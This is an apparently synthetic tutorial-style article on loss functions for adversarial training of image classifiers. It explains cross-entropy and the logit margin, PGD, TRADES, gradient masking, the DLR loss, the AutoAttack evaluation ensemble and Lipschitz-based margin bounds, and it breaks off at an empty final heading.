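# One-versus-the-rest and other classification losses for adversarial robustness

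## Adversarial training and the softmax cross-entropy loss

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input to cause an error. Deep neural networks lack this ability by default, and a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has already altered. Training minimizes a loss function, which computes a single number from the network's output and the correct label. The usual choice is the softmax cross-entropy loss, but researchers have proposed several replacements. The one-versus-the-rest loss splits a problem with many classes into one yes-or-no question per class. Others reweight the training images or act directly on the gap between the right class and its nearest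 rival.

### Logits, softmax and the logit margin

A classifier for $K$ classes takes an input $x$, here an image, and computes $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. These scores are the logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest one. Logits can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

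If $y$ is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to it:

$$\mathrm{CE}(z, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The loss approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches one and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero. Differentiating the two terms on the right gives the gradient with respect to each logit,

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

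where the last symbol equals 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. Gradient descent on the logits therefore raises the true logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers each wrong logit in proportion to its probability.

Given an image of a cat, a network with three classes (cat, dog and truck) might output logits of 2, 1 and −1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the loss is 0.349. The gradient with respect to the logits is roughly −0.295 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for truck, so training pushes the dog logit down about seven times as hard as the truck logit.

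The logit margin is the lead of the true class over its closest rival:

$$m = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k.$$

In the example, $m = 2 - 1 = 1$. A positive margin means a correct prediction; if the dog logit rose to 2.5, the margin would be −0.5 and the network would predict "dog". The truck logit has no effect on the margin unless it overtakes the dog logit. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses the same quantity with the opposite sign and calls it the logit margin loss, so a correct prediction has a negative value there. With either sign, the quantity is a difference between scores, not the distance one can move the image before the prediction changes.

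### What cross-entropy responds to

Dividing numerator and denominator of $p_y$ by $e^{z_y}$ puts the loss in a more telling form:

$$\mathrm{CE}(z, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}\Big).$$

The loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit in the example, which gives 7, 6 and 4, leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradient unchanged. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and −3 also leaves the prediction unchanged, but it raises $p_y$ to 0.952 and lowers the loss from 0.349 to 0.049. A network can therefore lower its loss on every image it already classifies correctly by scaling up its logits, without changing any decision. On images it misclassifies, the same scaling eventually raises the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out both properties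 and note that, as a result, once $p_y$ is close enough to one, the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero.

The same form of the loss shows how cross-entropy relates to the margin. The closest rival contributes $e^{-m}$ to the sum, and each of the other $K-2$ wrong classes contributes at most that much. Hence

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) \;\le\; \mathrm{CE}(z, y) \;\le\; \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{-m}\big),$$

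which also follows from a bound that Ding and colleagues prove for a smoothed version of the margin. When one strong rival dominates the sum, the loss sits close to the left-hand side. For the cat image the two ends are 0.313 and 0.551 and the actual loss is 0.349; after tripling, the left-hand side and the loss agree to three decimal places.

With several strong rivals, the margin determines the loss much less tightly. At $m = 0$, where the true class ties with its closest rival, a ten-class network can have a loss anywhere between 0.69, with a single strong rival, and 2.30, with all ten logits equal. Cross-entropy also becomes less sensitive to the margin as the margin grows. The slope of $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ is −0.5 at a margin of zero and about −0.007 at a margin of five. The slope never reaches zero, so widening the margin always reduces the loss, though soon by very little.

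### Adversarial examples and the threat model

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labels a whole column of subtly altered photographs as ostriches. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial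 Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of two photographs of a panda that look identical to a person, only one of which the network labels correctly.

To measure robustness one has to fix what the attacker may do. This is the threat model, the set of altered inputs that count as fair. In image classification it usually consists of all valid images $x + \delta$ whose perturbation $\delta$ satisfies

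$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

The L-infinity norm on the left is the largest change to any single coordinate, where a coordinate is the intensity of one colour at one pixel. An adversarial example is an image in this set that the network misclassifies even though it classifies the original $x$ correctly. The usual budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Digital images typically store intensities in 256 levels, so the attacker can shift each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The attacker can change all the values at once, 3,072 of them in a 32 by 32 colour image, in whichever directions do the most harm.

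Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopt this budget for two of the standard datasets in their public leaderboard of robust models, because such thresholds should leave the true label of each image unchanged. Ding and colleagues call the setting of $\varepsilon$ generally arbitrary and cite tests in which supposedly imperceptible changes were visible. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detection algorithms spot the altered images almost perfectly. These objections don't invalidate a comparison between two losses under the same budget, but they are reasons not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of safety in use.

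A trained network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Researchers cannot compute robust accuracy exactly for networks of useful size, so they run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed. The usual attack is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks and, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), the standard benchmark.

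### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. With $\theta$ for the parameters of the network, adversarial training seeks

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(z(x + \delta; \theta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

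The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss $L$. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make this highest loss small. Standard adversarial training (AT) uses cross-entropy as $L$.

A crude answer to the inner problem already existed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues that takes several smaller steps and clips the result to the budget. Mądry and colleagues use this iterative form, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD), and start it from a random point inside the allowed set.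 One step reads

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_t + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \mathrm{CE}(z(x + \delta_t), y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any perturbation that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it.

Suppose the perturbed cat image has the logits of the earlier example. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each coordinate $x_i$, $\sum_k (p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y])\, \partial z_k / \partial x_i$. Here that is −0.295 times the derivative of the cat logit, plus 0.259 times that of the dog logit, plus 0.035 times that of the truck logit. The loss therefore increases mainly when the cat logit falls and the dog logit rises. The attack uses only the sign of each derivative and moves each coordinate by, say, 2/255 in that direction. If an intensity were already 7/255 above its original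 value, another upward step would raise the difference to 9/255, and the projection would reduce it to 8/255. A downward step would leave it at 5/255.

After a fixed number of such steps, the network trains on the perturbed image as it would on an ordinary one. The justification is Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the whole minimax problem. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network layers are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They justify the method empirically instead. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the final loss values were close together with no outliers.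 They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much worse perturbations, but stronger attacks have since cast doubt on this.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with seven PGD steps per image reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The same kind of network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. Versions that used less compute failed at this perturbation budget. Networks trained on single-step perturbations resisted those perturbations but not PGD, and small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting one class for every image.

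### The usual setting

Most comparisons between losses use small images and two sizes of network. CIFAR-10 holds photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 holds similar photographs in a hundred classes, and SVHN holds digits cropped from pictures of house numbers. The smaller network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, often in a variant called PreActResNet-18. The larger is a WideResNet such as WRN-34-10, with 34 layers and ten times the usual width. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, train with ten PGD steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. Standard adversarial training with cross-entropy gave them these baselines, averaged over three runs:

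| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 81.6 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 85.6 | 51.9 |
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | 89.8 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 53.0 | 23.7 |

The standard deviations range from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, so a gain of half a point from a new loss may mean little. The wider network alone adds almost four points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so results from different architectures can't be used to compare losses. Kanai and colleagues also used robust accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training. That probably inflates all the absolute figures a little, though they applied the same rule to every method.

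### TRADES, and the place of the loss

Besides AT, the baseline that recurs most often is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed to balance accuracy on clean images against robustness. In its common form it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \mathrm{CE}(z(x), y) + \beta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \parallel p(x + \delta)\big) \Big].$$

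The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k / q_k)$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are equal. The first term trains the model to predict the correct label for the clean image. The second penalises any change in the output that a perturbation can cause and does not depend on the label. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability.

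Published versions of the TRADES loss differ in small ways. Zhang and colleagues write the second term as a general loss divided by a constant $\lambda$, so $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$, which they set to 1 or 6 in their main experiments. If that general loss is cross-entropy, their term differs from the divergence by an entropy term. They allow the two outputs in either order, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the output for the perturbed input first. The attack inside TRADES must start from small random noise, because at $\delta = 0$ the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

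TRADES rearranges the training objective but still relies on cross-entropy to fit the labels. The minimax formula does not require this, since Mądry and colleagues assume only "a suitable loss function" and mention cross-entropy as an example. Cross-entropy has stayed largely out of habit. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) observes that most training routines in data science use it. New defences also tend to build on existing objectives. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, adds two terms to a main loss that it takes unchanged from AT, TRADES or a similar method. Yet adversarial training uses the loss twice, in the attack that produces the training images and in the update that follows, and both times the factor $p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$ determines which logits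 move and how strongly.

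## How strong attacks test a loss-based defence

A standard PGD attack follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, whatever loss the defender used in training. If training with a new loss changes the size or spread of the logits, it also changes the gradients that the attack follows. The attack can then stall on an image even though an adversarial example exists, and researchers call the resulting apparent robustness gradient masking. Higher accuracy under PGD is therefore not enough to show that a new loss made the network harder to fool, because PGD may only have become worse at finding adversarial examples.

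### How the scale of the logits misleads PGD

Since the softmax probabilities add up to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image splits into a length and a direction:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1 - p_y) \sum_{k \neq y} w_k \,(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y), \qquad w_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_y}.$$

The residual $1 - p_y$ scales the whole gradient. The weights $w_k$ add up to one and determine which rival classes the attack promotes. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small residual would do no harm in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the gradient can round to zero and lose the signs PGD needs.

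If the logits are 5 for cat (the true class), 3 for dog and 0 for truck, the probability of cat is 0.876 and the residual is 0.124. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives 50, 30 and 0, which keeps the same decision but shrinks the residual to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Networks usually compute in 32-bit floats (float32), whose values just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the cat term drops out of the gradient. The dog term remains because float32 can represent numbers as small as $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The attack still raises the dog logit but no longer lowers the cat logit. Multiplying the original logits by 100 instead makes the probability of dog about $10^{-87}$, which is smaller than any positive float32 number. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and PGD stays at its starting point.

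Small logits cause a different problem. Dividing the original logits by 10 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0, with a large residual of 0.59. But the weight on dog falls from 0.95 to 0.57, and the remaining 0.43 goes to truck, which is far from overtaking cat. With a hundred classes and nearly equal logits, the attack spreads its weight over 99 wrong classes, although raising just one of them above the correct class would be enough.

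Croce and Hein demonstrated the rounding problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits was enough to make it effective. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the problem also affects more ordinary defences. They multiplied the logits of a TRADES network by factors from $10^{-3}$ to $10^3$, and its accuracy under PGD changed markedly even though the scaling did not alter any of its decisions.

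### The logit scaling test

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) check for this weakness by multiplying the logits by a positive constant $\alpha$ before the softmax, but only while PGD searches for a perturbation. They then give the resulting image to the original network. Scaling by a positive constant doesn't change which logit is largest, so any adversarial example for the scaled network is also one for the original. They repeat the attack for values of $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 100 and look for the lowest accuracy.

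For a network with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy was lowest at $\alpha = 1$, the unmodified attack. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 weakened the attack, and accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. For GAIRAT, a method that reweights the training images, the same change lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 43.9%. If accuracy is lowest at a value other than $\alpha = 1$, ordinary PGD overstated the network's robustness. Adding iterations to ordinary PGD does not replace this test, since even 200 small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

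Hitaj and colleagues say the fall occurs because scaling restores the gradient, and they cite an experiment by Croce and Hein. But Croce and Hein divided the logits by the factor, whereas multiplying them brings the softmax closer to saturation. The weights $w_k$ are a likelier explanation. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates them on the closest rival class, which helps when the logits are too close together for cross-entropy to single it out. The test is also limited because the tester has to search for $\alpha$ and use a single value for every image.

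### The difference of logits ratio

Instead of searching for a scale, an attacker can choose a loss that does not depend on it. Shifting or rescaling the logits does not change the decision, so it should not change the attack loss either. Shifts do not affect the logit margin, $m$, because a constant added to every logit cancels in the difference. However, rescaling does. An earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner maximises the negative margin, $-m$, so multiplying the logits by 10 also multiplies its loss by 10.

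Dividing the margin by another difference of logits removes the scale. The lead of the largest logit over the second largest would not work as the divisor, because for a correctly classified image it is the margin itself and the ratio would always be −1. Croce and Hein therefore use the lead over the third largest. If $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ are the classes in descending order of their logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

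$$\mathrm{DLR}(z, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The loss is −0.4 both for the logits 5, 3 and 0 (−2/5) and for the logits 50, 30 and 0 (−20/50). It lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive once another class has a higher logit than the true one.

Scaling the logits also leaves the gradient with respect to the pixels unchanged. At logits of 5, 3 and 0, the derivatives of the loss are −0.12 for cat, 0.20 for dog and −0.08 for truck. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes each of these derivatives a tenth as large, but it makes the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels ten times as large, so the two effects cancel. The attack lowers cat, raises dog and, to a lesser extent, lowers truck. It therefore tends to produce images on which the two leading classes nearly tie and the third trails behind.

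A variant of the loss aims at a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(z, y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The denominator has to change because $t$ may be the third-ranked class. With truck as the target, the old denominator would give −5/5, and the loss would stay at −1 as long as cat ranked first and truck third, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. If a fourth class has a logit of −1, the new denominator is 5.5 and the loss is −0.91, which the attack can improve. Targets help because an untargeted attack focuses on whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and that class may never overtake the true class even though another could.

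The strength of an attack depends on the loss it uses. Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, the same attack algorithm left an average accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the negative margin and 48.5% with DLR. The last two averages are close, as expected for an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient. On individual networks, however, the negative margin left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

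Xu and colleagues remove the scale in another way. They keep cross-entropy but replace each logit with the cosine of the angle between the network's last hidden features and that class's weight vector. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the probability of the true class can't come arbitrarily close to 1. The cosines ignore the lengths of the weight vectors and the bias terms, though, so the class with the largest cosine is not always the class the network predicts.

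### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined the new loss with other attacks in AutoAttack, whose settings are all fixed in advance so that it needs no tuning for a particular defence. Two of its four parts use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to plateau after a few iterations of PGD. APGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point found. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and then more often.

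The four attacks differ in what they optimise and in the information they use:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** runs for 100 steps without a target. It is the closest to the attack used in adversarial training. It also lowers the network's confidence in the true class, which helps against randomised defences.
- **Targeted APGD** maximises $\mathrm{DLR}_t$ for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes.
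- **Targeted FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. For each of nine targets it approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface, moves to the nearest point on it and repeats. It uses gradients of the logits and bypasses the softmax.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It alters a square patch at a random position, keeps the change if the output scores move towards an error, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network.

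An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

Square Attack reveals gradient masking because it compares the network's outputs at points a finite distance apart. A gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood, and a surface can be flat or jagged there while sloping clearly over a larger distance. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) exploits the same fact. It picks a random vector $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, evaluates the loss $L$ at two points on either side of the image, and uses

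$$\hat g = \frac{L(x + cv) - L(x - cv)}{2c}\, v$$

as an estimate of the gradient, averaged over many choices of $v$. The choice of loss still matters. If the logits are so large that cross-entropy rounds to zero at both points, the estimate is zero as well, whereas a loss based on the margin would register the difference. If a gradient-free attack succeeds where a gradient attack failed, the gradients were misleading. If it fails, the result is less informative, because random search in thousands of dimensions is inefficient. On networks with sound adversarial training, Square Attack usually finds fewer adversarial examples than APGD.

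### What happened to published defences

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised defences with a modified version of AutoAttack, and seven lost more than 10 points.

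Five of the CIFAR-10 results show different ways an evaluation can go wrong. They are for AT, TRADES, the network of Atzmon and colleagues, the bilateral adversarial training of Wang and Zhang, and the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. All figures are percentages, at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
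|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Bilateral training | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

AT and TRADES each lost about three points of robust accuracy, and the different gradient attacks gave roughly similar results on them. Cross-entropy was nearly useless as an attack loss on the network of Atzmon and colleagues, but the original paper had not relied on it, and the robust accuracy it reported was only three points too high. Bilateral training had appeared to be 20 points more robust than AT but was actually 17 points less robust. Square Attack would not have revealed this because it left the model's accuracy at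 66.8%, almost exactly the published figure, so gradient-free attacks can't replace a better attack loss.

The k-winners-take-all network shows why AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The network's output jumps as units switch on and off, so its gradient at one image is a poor guide to its output on nearby images. Against this network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack was the strongest single attack.

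Changing only the training loss can produce an even larger gap between attacks. One network was trained without adversarial examples, using a replacement for cross-entropy that prescribes where features should lie. Its accuracy was 89.5% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.0% under targeted APGD. Targeted APGD was the most reliable single attack across all the networks, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, so it is a sensible minimum test for any paper that proposes a new loss.

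### Cheaper evaluation

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but it is slow, and researchers have recently been looking for parts of it to omit.

In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each attack contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three networks with sound adversarial training, the two APGD attacks accounted for practically all the successes. On one of these, a WideResNet, APGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 28.6% of the images, and targeted APGD raised this to 32.2%. Adding FAB and Square Attack produced no further successes and increased the running time from 556 to 2,449 seconds. On a k-winners-take-all network, however, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for standard robust models and the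 full ensemble where gradient masking is suspected. A first evaluation of a new training loss has to rule out masking, so the two-attack shortcut is better suited to finished, well-understood methods.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), make the untargeted attack stronger instead. Their attack uses cross-entropy to initialise and DLR for the main run. An improved version first takes a few steps away from the class ranked tenth. On a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, APGD left 70.28% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68.23% with DLR, while the improved hybrid left 67.44%. All three took about 275 seconds. Targeted APGD left 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. Starting with DLR and continuing with cross-entropy was less effective than the reverse, leaving 69.55%. On SVHN, the gap between the hybrid and the targeted attack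 was wider, at 0.7 points. All the networks in the comparison were established robust models, so the results do not show how well the hybrid works when gradients are masked.

Other researchers run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and uses 2,500 CIFAR test images, a quarter of the full set. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error from sampling alone is then one percentage point, twice that of the full test set. Comparing two networks on the same images removes only part of this noise. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) works on ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest successful perturbation. One search per image gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, whereas APGD has to be run again for each one.

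### What AutoAttack does not settle

AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy can be loose. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, compared with 18.5% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking can also occur in differentiable networks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes it in a model with a fully differentiable added front end, and warns that black-box attacks such as Square can be weak against randomised ensembles. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, Li and colleagues found masking even in TRADES under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and $\beta$. The results of evaluating one network therefore may not hold for others trained with the same method.

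AutoAttack is also a fixed procedure, and it was proposed as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Researchers can, even unintentionally, select a loss or training setting because it does well against these four attacks. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. For a loss-based defence, this can mean attacking the quantity that determines the prediction, such as the distance to a class centre or code word, or searching over the logit scale. Since September 2021, AutoAttack's software has included automatic checks for cases in which the standard version may not suffice, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

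RobustBench tries to limit the problem by restricting what it accepts. The rules that Croce and colleagues publish with its software require that a network generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, compute its output without randomness, and not run an optimisation loop to do so. They argue that defences outside these limits often just obstruct gradient attacks, unless they offer provable guarantees. The maintainers run AutoAttack, but they also invite adaptive evaluations and want to show the lowest known robust accuracy. An early copy of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists one network at 52.81% instead of the 52.84% found by AutoAttack, because the original paper's attack was slightly stronger.

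A new training loss rarely breaks these rules. It changes the network's weights but adds no randomness and no inner loop, and the gradients are non-zero in exact arithmetic even where float32 rounds them to zero. A defence can therefore be accepted on the leaderboard and still have the scale effects described above. The main protection against these effects is the targeted DLR attack in AutoAttack.

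## Logit margin and distance to the decision boundary

The scale of the logits can interfere with an attack, and it can also make the logit margin $m$ a misleading measure of robustness. Robustness depends on how far the input can move before the prediction changes.

### Two kinds of margin

The input margin of a correctly classified image is the size of the smallest perturbation that brings the true class level with a rival:

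$$d(x) = \min_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x + \delta) \le 0.$$

The points where $m = 0$ form the decision boundary of the true class, so $d(x)$ is the distance from the image to that boundary. The network withstands every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$ exactly when $d(x) > \varepsilon$. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with an input margin above 8/255.

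One forward pass gives the logit margin exactly. Computing the input margin requires a search through thousands of dimensions, which Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, call intractable for deep networks. An attack gives only an upper bound on the input margin, because the boundary can be no further away than the adversarial example it finds.

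The two margins can rank images in opposite orders. Suppose that in the most damaging direction the logit margin of image A starts at 5 and falls by 500 per unit of distance, while that of image B starts at 1 and falls by 20. Image A reaches the boundary after 0.01, or about 2.6/255, and image B after 0.05, or about 12.8/255. Image A has five times the logit margin, but only image B survives an attack at 8/255. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, raise this objection against methods that use logit margins to decide which training images are vulnerable. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who devised the scale-invariant attack.)

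Researchers use the word "margin" on its own for both quantities. Kanai and colleagues use it only for the logit margin, and Ding and colleagues only for the distance to the decision boundary.

### A guarantee from Lipschitz constants

To get from one margin to the other, one has to know how fast the logits can change. The Lipschitz constant $L_k$ of logit $k$ is the smallest number for which

$$|z_k(x_1) - z_k(x_2)| \le L_k \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert_\infty$$

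holds for all pairs of inputs. Take any perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. It can't raise a wrong logit by more than $L_k \varepsilon$ or lower the true one by more than $L_y \varepsilon$. So for every wrong class $k$,

$$z_y(x+\delta) - z_k(x+\delta) \;\ge\; z_y(x) - z_k(x) - (L_k + L_y)\varepsilon \;\ge\; m - (L_{\max} + L_y)\varepsilon,$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest of the Lipschitz constants. If $m \ge (L_{\max} + L_y)\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is not negative, and no wrong class can overtake the true one. (Exact equality still allows a tie; any larger margin rules it out.) Put as a distance, the result is

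$$d(x) \ge \frac{m}{L_{\max} + L_y}.$$

If every logit has a Lipschitz constant of 10, a logit margin of about 0.63 is enough to guarantee robustness within a budget of 8/255. An image with $m = 1$ exceeds this margin and is at least 0.05 from the decision boundary.

The guarantee is conservative. It adds the largest possible rise of a wrong logit to the largest possible fall of the true one, though there may be no single perturbation that causes both. It uses the steepest logit even if that logit's class scores far below the top classes. The constants also cover all inputs, including ones that look nothing like photographs. An image can therefore fail the test and still be safe, which is why Kanai and colleagues call an image with $m < (L_{\max} + L_y)\varepsilon$ only a "potentially misclassified sample".

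### Counting potentially misclassified samples

Lipschitz constants of deep networks are hard to compute, so Kanai and colleagues replace $L_k$ with the gradient norm $\lVert \nabla_x z_k(x) \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the logit's derivatives at the image. The norm is a sum because an attacker who moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the worse direction changes a linear function by $\varepsilon$ times that amount. The largest gradient norm over all inputs equals $L_k$, so the norm at any one image is at most $L_k$. Any image that fails the test with gradient norms would therefore fail it with the true constants, but an image that passes might fail with them too. As a result, the method undercounts potentially misclassified samples, and passing does not guarantee that an image is robust.

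Networks with a high share of such samples among the test images nevertheless had low robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong attack. Most methods that concentrate training on vulnerable images had a higher share than AT. The switching one-versus-the-rest loss (SOVR), which Kanai and colleagues propose, had a lower share than AT, although the difference was small on CIFAR-100.

The count relies on the gradient at the image itself, so a network whose logits are nearly flat there but steep a short distance away would get a misleadingly good score. This is also one way gradient masking makes attacks fail. The count can help explain a difference that AutoAttack has already confirmed, but it can't replace the attack.

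### The rescaling objection

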